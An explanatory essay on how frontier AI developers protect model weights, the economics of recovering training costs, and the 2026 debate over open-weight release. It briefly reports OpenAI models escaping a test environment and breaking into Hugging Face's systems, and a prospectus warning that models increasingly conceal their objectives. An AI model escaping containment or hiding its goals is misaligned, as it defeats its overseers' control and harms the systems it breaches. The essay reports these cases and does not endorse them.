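# Intellectual property, open release and who captures the returns of transformative AI

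## What it means to own a frontier AI model

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. Most are large language models, programs that produce text, computer code or a series of actions in response to a request. A company makes one by training it on a very large body of data, which produces a file of numbers called the weights. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and everyone else has to use it through someone who can.

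A developer can keep the weights secret and sell only access to the model, let others use or host the model on set terms, or publish the weights for anyone to download. This choice would matter most for transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did, for example by doing most research and office work. The choice would then affect how concentrated the market becomes, who can control a dangerous model, and how fast the benefits reach people.

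At the end of 2026, the strongest models on public sale come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, which do not release those models' weights. Chinese laboratories make the best models with downloadable weights. *Comparison of Open-Weight Models* (2026), by the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, ranked Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro first in mid-November, ahead of models from DeepSeek and Z AI, with the American company Thinking Machines fourth. The performance gap between the open and closed models can be small. When Kimi K3.1 Pro went on sale in October, before the closed companies' November releases, Artificial Analysis scored it at 55, against 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 for the OpenAI and Google flagships, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026).

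### What a developer holds

No single legal title covers a model. The American chapter of Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026*, written by lawyers at Sidley Austin, discusses separately which kind of protection fits the training data, the code and methods, the weights, the running service and the outputs.

Developers gather much of their training data from the public internet and do not own the individual works in it. The United States, unlike the European Union, has no separate database right based on the investment that went into a collection. Its copyright law gives a compilation only thin protection, and only if the selection is original. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, doubt that scraping whatever is available meets that test. So developers rely on keeping the collection secret. Their right to use it is also open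 to challenge. In *Bartz v Anthropic*, a federal court held in 2025 that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not, and the case ended in a settlement of about $1.5 billion.

Copyright covers the code that engineers write, but not the method the code carries out. Patents can cover methods, but an applicant in the United States has to claim a specific improvement in how a computer or model works. The federal patent appeals court held in *Recentive v Fox* that applying generic machine learning to a new field is not enough. The patent office has since become more welcoming to AI claims, but a patent still requires the applicant to publish the invention. The office's appeal board rejected one application that disclosed neither the algorithm nor the way it generated its scores, and accepted another that set out the type of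 model, its inputs and outputs, and the training method. A frontier developer that met this standard for its best training technique would reveal that technique to its rivals, so patents on selected improvements are common, while patents on the core of a model are of secondary importance.

The weights are the most valuable piece, but copyright and patents protect them the least. Henderson and Lemley give two reasons to doubt that copyright applies. First, American law requires a human author, and nobody writes the billions of numbers in a model. Engineers choose the data and the training method, but the training process sets the numbers, much as a patron instructs an artist without painting the picture. Second, the statute excludes procedures and methods of operation, which weights appear to be. One reasonable objection is that courts protect object code, the ones and zeros of an ordinary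 program, which nobody writes by hand either. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a mechanical translation of something a programmer did write, whereas weights have no such original. Their answer is persuasive but untested in court. According to Chambers, no American decision had squarely established copyright in weights as of mid-2026. Patents are no substitute, because bare numerical values are not patentable. The French law firm Dreyfus reaches much the same conclusion in *How to protect an AI trained model* (2026), which states that a trained model is neither a protected database nor a copyright work as such, and is not patentable without some further technical effect.

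That leaves trade secrecy, which suits weights fairly well. Trade secret law protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, provided the holder takes reasonable measures to keep it secret. For a model, those measures include encryption, tiered staff access, confidentiality agreements, and monitoring for attempts to extract the weights through the service.

Developers exercise technical control over a model through the running service. The weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers send requests and receive only the answers. The developer can refuse a customer, watch for misuse and close an account. Account closure is the sanction companies have used in practice. OpenAI, for instance, banned a software developer who had used its model to build a chatbot "clone" of an American presidential candidate.

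A developer's legal position is weakest over its model's outputs. OpenAI and Anthropic assign to the user whatever rights they may have in an answer, but this gives users little, since machine-written text without a human author has no copyright in the United States. Developers' terms commonly forbid customers to use the answers to build a competing model, but those terms bind only people who agreed to them. They don't bind a rival who collects answers that a customer posted online. Some American courts will also refuse to enforce a contract that forbids copying what copyright law leaves free to copy. As of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its responsible-use terms. Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context* explains that it is also unsettled whether a rival who pays for access and trains on the answers (a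 practice called distillation) breaks trade secret law.

### How secrecy differs from a patent

A patent lets an inventor stop others from using an invention for a term that normally runs 20 years from filing, in exchange for publishing it. A trade secret has no fixed term and requires no publication, but it does not protect against a rival who finds the same thing independently or works it out from a product bought on the open market.

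A drug patent discloses the compound, and generic drug makers can look up roughly when it expires. A closed AI model has no equivalent expiry date. Its developer keeps exclusivity, the power to stop others from selling the same thing, until a competitor catches up or the secret gets out. Before that happens, neither patent nor trade secret law requires the developer to publish the weights, however long it takes.

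A leak of model weights is hard to reverse. In 2023, after the weights of Meta's first Llama model spread beyond the researchers Meta had given access, the company sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted copies. The copies multiplied, recipients contested the notices, and Meta gave up.

Companies outside AI also rely on secrecy and speed. *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (Cuntz, Fink and Stamm, 2024) cites survey evidence that companies often get more of their return on innovation from being first, from secrecy and from sales and service than from patents. Lead time matters most in electronics, and patents matter most in the life sciences. Judging by how they protect their weights, AI developers are more like electronics firms.

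### Three regimes, and the steps between them

A **proprietary** or closed model is one whose weights stay with the developer, so others can use it only as a paid service. Claude Opus 5.5 is a current example. **Licensed access** means that others may use or host a model on set terms, whether the developer agrees to those terms or a law imposes them. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, describe the most common voluntary form, in which a cloud company serves a closed developer's model to its own customers, as Google Cloud does for Anthropic and Microsoft Azure for OpenAI. An **open-weight** model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and modify, even if the training data and code stay secret. Moonshot posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on Hugging Face, the main public repository for model weights, in early November, according to TechNode's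 *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

Moonshot had sold the same model only as a service for the two weeks before that, so a model can move from one regime to another. There are also positions in between, which differ mostly in how much the developer can still prevent.

| Arrangement | Who has the weights | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Service only | The developer | Close any account, change or withdraw the model |
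| Service for vetted customers | The developer | The same, and turn people away before first use |
| Hosting by partners | The developer and a few cloud companies | Enforce or end the hosting contract |
| Weights under a restrictive licence | Anyone who downloads them | Sue, if a court will uphold the licence |
| Weights under a permissive licence | Anyone who downloads them | Very little |

"Anyone" in the last two rows needs some qualification. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion weights, far more than a personal computer can handle, so most people use it through a company with a data centre. Artificial Analysis counted 18 companies offering it in November, including Moonshot.

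*Unlocking the Weights* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists the usual terms of restrictive licences: limits on commercial use or volume, bans on particular uses, requirements to display the developer's brand, and prohibitions on using the model to train a competitor. Z AI instead released GLM-5.2 under the permissive MIT software licence, which allows almost anything, but did not disclose its training data (*Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*). Permissive licences are more common than restrictive ones. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026 and found that 61.4% had permissive licences and 17.8% had custom licences that restricted use.

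The two kinds of licence may differ less in court than on paper. A licence is permission to do something that the owner could otherwise forbid. If nobody has copyright in the weights, a restrictive licence may have nothing to license, and the developer has to rely on contract, which is hard to enforce against people who are not party to it. Developers also add to the confusion. Chae and colleagues point out that Alibaba releases its Qwen models mostly under Apache 2.0, whose broad grant leaves no room for limits on use, but separately publishes a usage policy that sets such limits. As the law stands, a developer loses much of its control when it releases the weights, and the wording of the licence has much less effect.

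### Fixed cost, running cost and price

Developers guard their weights mainly because training is expensive and copying is nearly free. Suppose a model costs $1 billion to train and $1 per million tokens to run. A token is the unit of text, about a word or less, that companies use to measure and price usage. Economists call the training cost a fixed cost, because it stays the same however much people use the model, and the running cost a marginal cost, the cost of serving a little more.

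At a price of $1 per million tokens, each sale only covers its own cost, so the developer never recovers the $1 billion it spent. At $5, the developer keeps $4 on every million tokens and recovers the $1 billion after selling 250 trillion tokens. But a user who values a million tokens at $3 won't buy them, although serving that user would cost only $1.

A single price may be unable to both serve every user and pay for a model's training. Suppose one group of users would buy 300 million units of a million tokens each and values every unit at $8, while a second group would buy 100 million units and values them at $3. At $5, only the first group buys. The developer earns $1.2 billion above running costs, enough to pay for the training with $200 million to spare, but the second group forgoes $200 million of benefit. At $3, the highest price at which everyone buys, the developer earns only $800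 million above running costs, and it would not have trained the model if it had foreseen this.

The problem has several partial solutions. A seller can charge different users different prices, as Moonshot does to a small extent by offering a version of Kimi K3.1 Pro that runs two to three times as fast for about twice the price. A government or a patron can pay for the training. Or the developer can give the weights away and make money from something else. Other companies then host the model too, and competition pushes the price towards the $1 it costs to run. Users who value it at $3 are no longer priced out, but the developer's other income has to cover the billion.

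The example leaves out time, but real developers train a successor within months and so incur the fixed cost repeatedly. To recover it, they need exclusivity for long enough to pay for the next model.

Kenneth Arrow described the general problem in 1962. A market left alone will produce too few inventions, because many people can use an invention at once and the inventor may be unable to stop them. Patents are one answer. Cuntz and colleagues add a complication that matters for AI in particular, because people use models to invent other things. If the maker of such a tool earns too little from it, the inventions that depend on it come more slowly, but an owner with too much control can hold up later inventors.

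### Who keeps the gains

Appropriability is economists' term for the share of an innovation's value that its maker can keep. David Teece's 1986 paper *Profiting from Technological Innovation* is the standard account of what determines it. Teece wanted to explain why innovators so often lose out to imitators, customers and suppliers. A well-known case in the paper is EMI, the British company that brought the CT scanner to market in the early 1970s, lost its lead to competitors such as General Electric within a few years, and then left the business.

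Part of the explanation is the appropriability regime. In a later restatement, *Capturing Value from Technological Innovation*, Teece defines this as the factors, other than the structure of firms and markets, that govern an innovator's ability to capture the profits. The two most important are how hard the technology is to copy and how well legal protection works. Timing also matters, since an imitator can do well by entering just as an industry settles on a standard design. The rest of the explanation is complementary assets, the other things an innovation needs before it earns money. For the CT scanner, those were manufacturing, trained sales staff and a service network in hospitals, and General Electric had them. Teece argued that where copying is easy, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the complementary assets, and the inventor may get little of it.

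For a frontier model, the complementary assets are chips, data centres, customers and a trusted brand. A closed developer has weak legal protection, but its model is hard to copy while the weights stay secret, so it can hope to profit from the model itself. Once the weights are public, copying costs next to nothing, and the developer's earnings depend on which of the complementary assets it owns. A company with a large cloud business or a popular consumer product can therefore better afford to release weights than a company whose income comes from the model itself.

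Innovators usually capture a small share of the value they create. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), William Nordhaus modelled an innovation as a fall in the cost of production. The innovator profits by keeping the price above the new, lower cost. As competitors catch up, this margin shrinks and the saving passes to buyers. Using data on productivity and profits in American non-farm business from 1948 to 2001, Nordhaus estimated that innovators at first captured around 7% of the gain, and judged that this margin shrank by about 20% a year. By this estimate, innovators kept about 2.2% of an innovation's social value over its whole life, and nearly all the rest went to consumers.

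If something like this held for AI, most of the return on a frontier model would not appear in its developer's accounts. It would take the form of cheaper services, time saved and new products made by others. In the invented example, the first group's gain of $3 per million tokens is a return on the training, just as the developer's profit is. The $2 that the second group would have gained at a price of $1 would also have been a return.

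The 2% figure is an average over a whole economy and half a century, and there are good reasons not to treat it as a forecast for AI. The method credits measured productivity growth to innovators who might have profited from it, although some of that growth came from public research and freely shared ideas. It counts only profits above an ordinary return on capital as the innovators' reward, so an error in the assumed return directly changes the result. It also leaves out what inventors earned as salary. The share captured varies widely between, say, a patented drug and a better warehouse layout, and the data stop in 2001, before the rise of today's largest software platforms. The low figure also depends heavily on profit margins shrinking by a fifth every year, so a developer whose competitors took many years to catch up would keep far more than 2%.

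## The case for keeping models proprietary

The case for proprietary models combines a commercial argument and a safety argument. The commercial argument is that developers spend billions of dollars training a frontier model because they expect a profit, and since copying is cheap, that profit disappears unless something keeps copies off the market. The safety argument is that a developer can monitor, correct and withdraw a model that stays on its own servers, and that governments can regulate a few accountable firms more easily than everyone who has downloaded a model.

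Anthropic's documents are a good place to examine both. The company depends on closed models for its income, and in 2026 it published its accounts and a long statement on open weights.

### The cost of training

Anthropic filed the prospectus for its first public sale of shares in October 2026. It spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of that year, nearly four times as much as in the first half of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That figure covers both training new models and running its Claude models for customers, but even a third of it would be about $3 billion.

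Until recently, sales could not cover spending like this. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reported revenue of $4.6 billion for 2025 and an operating loss of $8.06 billion. Investors covered the loss and provided much more. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company has raised $141 billion, of which it has $131 billion on hand, and has committed to buy roughly $800 billion of computing. Few investors would invest that much in a product they expected the company to sell at cost.

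In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's revenue reached $16.3 billion, its operating loss shrank to $693 million, and its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*. (The net loss of $80.7 billion is mostly an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes.) Customers of the current models now pay for much of the work on the next ones. A cheap copy of a current model would therefore take sales today and give investors less reason to fund a successor.

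### Why cheap copying threatens the profit

*Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (Arrow, 1962) gives the classic form of this argument. Arrow treated research as the production of information, which any buyer can reproduce at little or no cost unless the law prevents it. Property rights give someone a reason to pay for the research, but Arrow also argued that to the extent an owner succeeds in profiting from information, too few people use it.

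In *The Optimal Life of a Patent* (1967), Nordhaus started from the same peculiarity and described three possible outcomes in a market without intervention: firms may not produce the information, may keep it to themselves, or may sell it under imperfect competition. He considered all three inefficient and saw a case for a patent system or government control.

The hypothetical model described earlier costs $1 billion to train and, at a price of $5, earns $1.2 billion above running costs. If those sales are spread evenly over a year, the developer earns $100 million a month and recovers the training cost after ten months. If a free copy appears after six months and competition pushes the price down to the running cost of $1, the developer will have earned $600 million, which is $400 million less than it spent on training. A developer that expected this would not have trained the model.

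In this example exclusivity has to last ten months. Some further time is justified because the profit has to compensate for the risk that a training run fails. But every extra month shuts out the users who value the model at $3, who together lose about $17 million of benefit a month. Nordhaus's theory of patents weighs these two effects, and Scherer (2014), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, credits him with deriving the patent life that maximises social welfare. So the incentive argument supports only enough exclusivity to motivate the research. It does not support keeping weights secret forever, although trade secret law allows this.

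Arrow also noticed that buyers of information cannot judge its worth until they have seen it, and by then they have it for nothing. A hosted model avoids this problem because customers can try it without receiving the weights. But Arrow warned that using information productively "is bound to reveal it, at least in part", and distillation is an example. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks distillation can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, though not level with it. An early 2026 essay in the newsletter Interconnects predicts that the closed laboratories will respond by delaying outside software developers' access to their best models. If they do, protecting their profits will slow the spread of the technology.

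One good reply to the copying premise is that being first may be profitable enough even without a barrier to copying. Scherer complains that the theory and the usual rationale for patents almost entirely ignore this possibility. In AI, a company that combines the model with its own software and servers may keep customers even after a similar model becomes free. The Interconnects essay predicts that people who rely on coding agents will keep paying much more for the best product.

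The other reply comes from Arrow himself, who concluded that the government, or some other body that does not answer to profit and loss, should finance research, rather than that society should rely on exclusive rights. His premises support proprietary models only if no public or charitable funder would pay on a comparable scale. This seems likely at present, given the sums in Anthropic's accounts, but it is a claim about budgets and politics and does not follow from the economics of information.

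### What a developer can do with a model on its own servers

Anthropic set out its safety case during a dispute in Washington over open-weight models. In July 2026 the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 came close to American frontier performance at a fraction of the cost, and the Trump administration weighed action against such models, according to *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (Axios, 2026). Dozens of companies signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter opposing restrictions. Anthropic was the only frontier laboratory that declined to sign, according to *Anthropic's lonely island* (Axios).

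In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei opposes a ban on open-weight models and describes those without dangerous capabilities as "a public good", because they cost nothing beyond the computing needed to run them. Amodei's greatest worry is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has and use it for military superiority or repression. Amodei considers open release irrelevant to this danger, since the worst case might be a model that a state trains in secret for its own army.

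Openness does matter to Amodei's other worry, which is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will have serious alignment problems, meaning they pursue goals their developers did not intend. Open weights potentially carry more risk here because developers find it very difficult to put safeguards on them, cannot easily monitor how people use them, and cannot take them back.

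The developer of a hosted model can watch for misuse and close accounts. It can also retrain the model or add a filter, and every customer gets the corrected version at once. If neither fix is enough, it can switch the model off. Anthropic did that with its Fable and Mythos models in June 2026, after the American government put export controls on them over a security vulnerability whose seriousness the company disputed. According to The Next Web, Anthropic could not practically enforce the controls' nationality rule on a shared cloud service, so it withdrew both models worldwide, and they stayed offline for nearly three weeks.

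The episode is good evidence that a developer can withdraw a model, but much weaker evidence that doing so reduces danger. Anthropic objected that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, already had the capability that worried the government. Switching off one model does little if customers can get the same help elsewhere, and they could get it from a single comparable model with public weights. So the benefit of control depends on what other developers have released.

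Keeping a model proprietary also helps its developer detect misuse. Anthropic estimated in its prospectus that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies. The maker of a downloaded model could hardly have caught them, though Anthropic did so only after they had used the service. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the company also warned in the prospectus that its ability to measure how well its models are aligned "may decline" because the models are getting better at concealing their objectives.

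The open letter's signatories argue that broad access helps people build safeguards and defend themselves. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In biology, for example, a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence takes years to develop and distribute. Giving attackers and defenders the same model at the same time would then favour the attackers. The argument is weaker where defenders can act as fast as attackers, for instance by using the model to find and fix faults in their own software. Amodei does not consider the question settled, and wants tests before release to decide it.

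### Whether a few firms are easier to regulate

A regulator needs someone who can carry out its orders. After a government gave Anthropic an order in June, two models went offline everywhere. If the weights had been public, copies would have kept running even if Anthropic had obeyed the order in full.

Anthropic has proposed a body like the US Federal Aviation Administration to screen advanced models before release. According to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), it also endorsed a version of a Massachusetts bill that would require independent tests for catastrophic risk every six months, with public reports of the results, and would let the state's attorney general sue companies that did not comply. Rules like these suit companies that regulators can locate, that have lawyers to handle compliance and that could lose money in a lawsuit.

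But Amodei does not claim in the statement that having few firms is an advantage, and one of the three measures it supports shows the limits of that claim. Besides keeping advanced chips away from China and acting against industrial-scale distillation, Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, with an exemption for weaker ones such as those from start-ups and universities. Such tests can be required before release from open developers as well as closed ones. Moonshot, a single company, posted the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on a single day, so there was a clear point at which to test the model. The main obstacle in that case is that Moonshot is Chinese, and Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global and include China.

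If a test later turns out to have missed something, a regulator can order a closed developer to fix the model. For an open model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, the regulator would have to reach the 18 companies that were hosting it in November and everyone else who had kept a copy.

Having few firms can weaken the incentive to innovate, and the commercial case for proprietary models should account for this. Arrow compared a monopolist's reward for inventing with a newcomer's. Suppose an established company earns $800 million a year from its current model, and a much better one would earn $1.2 billion. The company gains only $400 million a year by replacing its own product, whereas a newcomer that took the market would gain the full $1.2 billion. Arrow defined monopoly as a market that others cannot enter, so a company with a temporary lead that newcomers can still overtake is closer to competition.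 The incentive argument therefore supports protecting each new model from copying, but not protecting the leading companies from new rivals. Barriers to entry may make regulation easier, but they weaken the incentive that exclusivity is supposed to provide.

### Where the commercial and safety arguments part

A model that only translates restaurant menus is expensive to train and cheap to copy, so its developer has a sound commercial reason to keep the weights secret, but no safety reason. If a government paid for a model that was expert in engineering viruses, nobody would need to recover the cost from customers, but the safety case for keeping the weights secret would be very strong.

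The commercial and safety arguments also support secrecy for different lengths of time. The commercial argument holds until the developer has earned a sufficient return. The safety argument holds until the danger has passed, perhaps because defences have improved or equally capable weights are already public, which could take a few months or many years. Safety also does not require a high price. A developer that sold access at cost, or let a few vetted companies host the model, would give up the profit but keep most of the control.

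The commercial and safety arguments for keeping models proprietary differ most in what they imply for the law. The commercial argument explains why a developer would keep its own weights secret, but it doesn't justify stopping a rival from giving its weights away. Only a safety argument could justify that, and only for models with dangerous capabilities.

### The charge of self-interest

Restricting open weights would help companies that sell closed models, whatever the purpose, and critics accuse those companies of using safety as cover. David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, warns of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies by making it harder for competitors to release models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya criticises two of Anthropic's complaints. It finds the objection to distillation hard to understand from an industry that has been sued for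 training on allegedly pirated books. It also notes that Anthropic sells to the American government and its defence agencies, so the company's warnings about China concern which state has the capability. The firm accepts that this position may be right as American policy but denies that it is a safety argument.

Amodei replies that Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. He concedes that banning American businesses from using them would shield American AI companies from competition, but says "that has never been my goal". He argues that such a ban would do nothing for safety because the people planning attacks are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. He adds that he expressed the same views six months earlier, before the dispute began, in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*.

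The reply rebuts the charge that Anthropic wanted a ban, since the company publicly opposed the measure that would have protected it most directly. It is less convincing against the broader suspicion, because chip controls and action against distillation would both slow the Chinese laboratories that make the best open models, and Anthropic would gain commercially from that even if its concerns were sincere. The company's legal form reflects this mixture of motives. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly.

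A company's motives matter when the company holds the evidence, as it largely does for misuse of a closed model, because outsiders cannot check how much its monitoring catches. But those motives do not make its argument false. A critic can reasonably accept Amodei's reasoning about open weights and still want someone other than Anthropic to run the tests.

### What would test the premises

Whether expected profit pays for frontier training is an empirical question. The relevant evidence includes what developers spend on training alone, how much money comes from funders who do not need a return, and whether companies in other industries do more research when their exclusivity lasts longer. Hardly anyone disputes that weights are cheap to copy, but how much profit a copy takes away is uncertain. It depends on how many months pass before an open-weight model matches a closed one, how the closed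 model's price and sales then change, and whether developers who release weights can earn enough in other ways to train the next model.

A developer can switch off a hosted model but cannot recall a downloaded one. Researchers need to measure how much misuse closed developers detect and how soon, how easily outsiders can strip the safeguards from released weights, and how much those weights add to what an attacker could already do. The history of regulating industries with a few large firms could show whether governments controlled those firms or came under their influence. The argument also depends on how much power a few companies and their governments should have over a general-purpose technology, a judgement that history cannot settle.

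## The case for releasing the weights

Advocates of open release start, as Arrow did, from the low cost of copying. The weights of Kimi K3, which Moonshot published in July 2026, fill 1.56 terabytes. A fast data-centre connection can move them in under half an hour, and a university that downloads them takes nothing away from a bank that already has them. Once someone has paid for the training, keeping the weights secret shuts out people who could have used them without leaving anyone else worse off, as the $5 price did in the earlier example.

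### Innovation without monopoly

Defenders of secrecy reply that nobody would have trained the model without the $5 price. The economists Michele Boldrin and David Levine reject the premise of this reply in *Against Intellectual Monopoly* (2008). They separate two rights that are usually both called intellectual property. They defend a creator's right to sell a creation and to keep whatever advantage comes from having made it first, but they reject the legal power to control what buyers do with their copies, which they call a monopoly. They conclude that governments should eliminate the current patent and copyright systems.

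The theory behind this comes from Boldrin and Levine. Their *Perfectly Competitive Innovation* (1997) disputes what many economists had held, that innovation needs monopoly because any number of people can use an idea at once. It argues that people can use an idea only after it exists in some concrete form, such as a book, a machine or a trained engineer, and that the first copies are scarce. Buyers will pay extra for an early copy because they can use it sooner and make further copies from it. That income may cover the cost of the invention even if the inventor has no control over later copies.

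Suppose, as before, that a free copy arrives after six months and leaves the developer $400 million short of its training cost. If ten cloud companies would each pay $40 million to offer the model from its first day, the developer breaks even.

But the mechanism weakens as copying gets faster, and a file of weights takes much less time to reproduce than a steam engine or a skilled engineer. If the first cloud company to pay could pass the file to the other nine that evening, those nine would wait. An AI developer would have to rely on the other sources of income that Boldrin and Levine list, such as lead time, experience, reputation and the sale of related products. Moonshot made limited use of its lead time by selling Kimi K3 as a service for 11 days before it published the weights.

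Boldrin and Levine's best-known historical case is James Watt's steam engine. They report that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year while Watt's patents lasted, and more than 4,000 a year over the following thirty years. Fuel efficiency barely changed under the patents but rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835. They blame Watt for using the patent to block the high-pressure engine. The timing fits their account, but a before-and-after comparison cannot separate the effect of the patents ending from the effects of other changes in British industry at the time.

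In *The Case against Patents* (2013), Boldrin and Levine make the narrower claim that no empirical evidence shows that patents increase innovation or productivity. They accept that a well-designed patent system might help at a certain time and place, but doubt that governments can keep one well designed. *A World Without Intellectual Property?*, a review of their book, agrees that the American system has many flaws and that inventors have other ways to earn a return. But the reviewer thinks Boldrin and Levine overlook important functions of intellectual property and would do better to analyse reforms that have some chance of being adopted.

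Boldrin and Levine's argument applies to AI less directly than it first appears, because they object to the statutory right to control copies, while closed developers rely mainly on secrecy. So their argument doesn't oblige anyone to publish weights. It does undermine the claim that nobody would innovate if copying were legal, and with it the case for new laws to stop customers from learning from a model's answers.

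### What users gain

In the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026), Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer credit much of the success of Chinese models to competition among the companies that host them. Amazon, Microsoft and smaller specialists can all offer the same model, so its price falls towards the cost of computing.

Publishing the weights does not guarantee lower prices. On the day Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, seven companies were already selling access through the marketplace OpenRouter. Most of them charged the same as Moonshot, $3 per million tokens of input and $15 per million of output (Willison 2026, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*). The licence may be part of the reason. A company that sells access to models must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over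 12 months. Moonshot can therefore ask the largest hosts for a share of their income. The argument about price works best for a model with a permissive licence.

Users with their own copy can also do work that a closed developer's safeguards would block. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the company that runs the model repository. Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models, but their guardrails blocked much of the work because it involved real attack code. It switched to Z AI's open-weight GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own hardware. *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (Uren, 2026) reports that the company analysed more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days, without any sensitive data leaving its systems. Attackers could use the same freedom from safeguards, so the episode is stronger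 evidence that defenders need such models than that the models help defenders more than attackers.

Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) adds that a model running inside a vehicle or a rescue drone avoids the delay of contacting a distant server and keeps working when the connection fails. Outside developers can also build software around an open model and adapt it to tasks its maker would never pursue. Small models give more users this independence because large ones need more hardware. Moonshot AI's announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), recommends running K3 on a system with 64 or more AI chips.

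Openness also allows outside inspection. Weights are much harder to read than source code, but researchers can run the model as often as they like, alter it and measure what happens inside it, without needing the developer's permission. Gupta, Fuller and Speer cite independent tests which found that Chinese open models are far easier than American ones to persuade to break their safety rules, and that several write less secure code for some users than for others. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint investigation with the House's select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, concluded that ordinary evaluations may not detect some of the ways these models behave differently.

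Advocates also like that nobody can switch off a downloaded model. The government order that took Fable and Mythos offline in June 2026 would not have stopped a company from running its own copy. But a developer's control over its model can also restrain powerful users. In February 2026 Anthropic refused the Pentagon's demand to remove safeguards on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons (PPC Land, 2026). With open weights, the Pentagon could have removed the safeguards itself.

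### Kimi K3 and the letter of July 2026

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The company conceded that the model trailed Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall. But in blind tests by the evaluator Arena, developers preferred it to every leading American model for building the visible part of websites and apps, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). K3 was priced at about the level of Anthropic's mid-tier models, which is not especially cheap for a Chinese model.

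On 20 July, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported that parts of the administration wanted to restrict such models and had tried before. In 2025 the Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, a trade blacklist that would effectively cut off American access without a licence. The White House had considered an executive order letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared stifling innovation had stopped these efforts, but some of them had since left the government.

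The administration then accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions and Entity List designations would be "on the table". Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) described this as an attempt to punish Chinese companies while still defending open models and ordinary distillation. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the companies with most to lose from K3, doubted distillation could explain the model's performance. That same week, British and American government testers found K3 was much worse at hacking than other frontier models.

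*Open Weights and American AI Leadership* appeared on 24 July. Its signatories recall that the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose software now supports most of the internet, challenged the belief that software advances only under tight control. They claim that open weights let start-ups, universities and public institutions build on advanced models without paying frontier prices for every task, and let customers avoid depending on a single provider. They ask policymakers to widen access to computing, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. They also want the law to address unlawful extraction from closed models without restricting distillation in general.

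The signatories concede that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that closed models are dangerous too, because intruders can breach them and outsiders may not notice when they fail. Amodei accepted much of what they said about access and competition, though not about defence. The comparison with open-source software is also weaker on safety than on cost. Nobody can read a model's weights the way a program's maintainers read its code to find a fault and publish a correction, and releasing a corrected model does nothing about the copies that attackers keep.

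The number of signatories grew after the letter was published. Fortune (2026) reported 25 organisations on the day of publication, PPC Land reported 77 a few days later, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Microsoft, which organised the letter, later published a version with 273 names, still dated 24 July.

Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* observed that none of the original 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, although Microsoft hosts OpenAI's models for its cloud customers. Several signatories sell products needed to run open models, such as Nvidia's chips and Dell's servers. Later signatories included the chipmakers AMD, Intel and Groq and the cloud companies CoreWeave, Nebius and Lambda. A customer who pays nothing for the weights has more to spend on chips, servers and cloud computing.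 Google and OpenAI, which sell closed frontier models, signed within days. Their support is harder to explain by self-interest, since restrictions on Chinese models would have protected them, but signing a letter required little of them.

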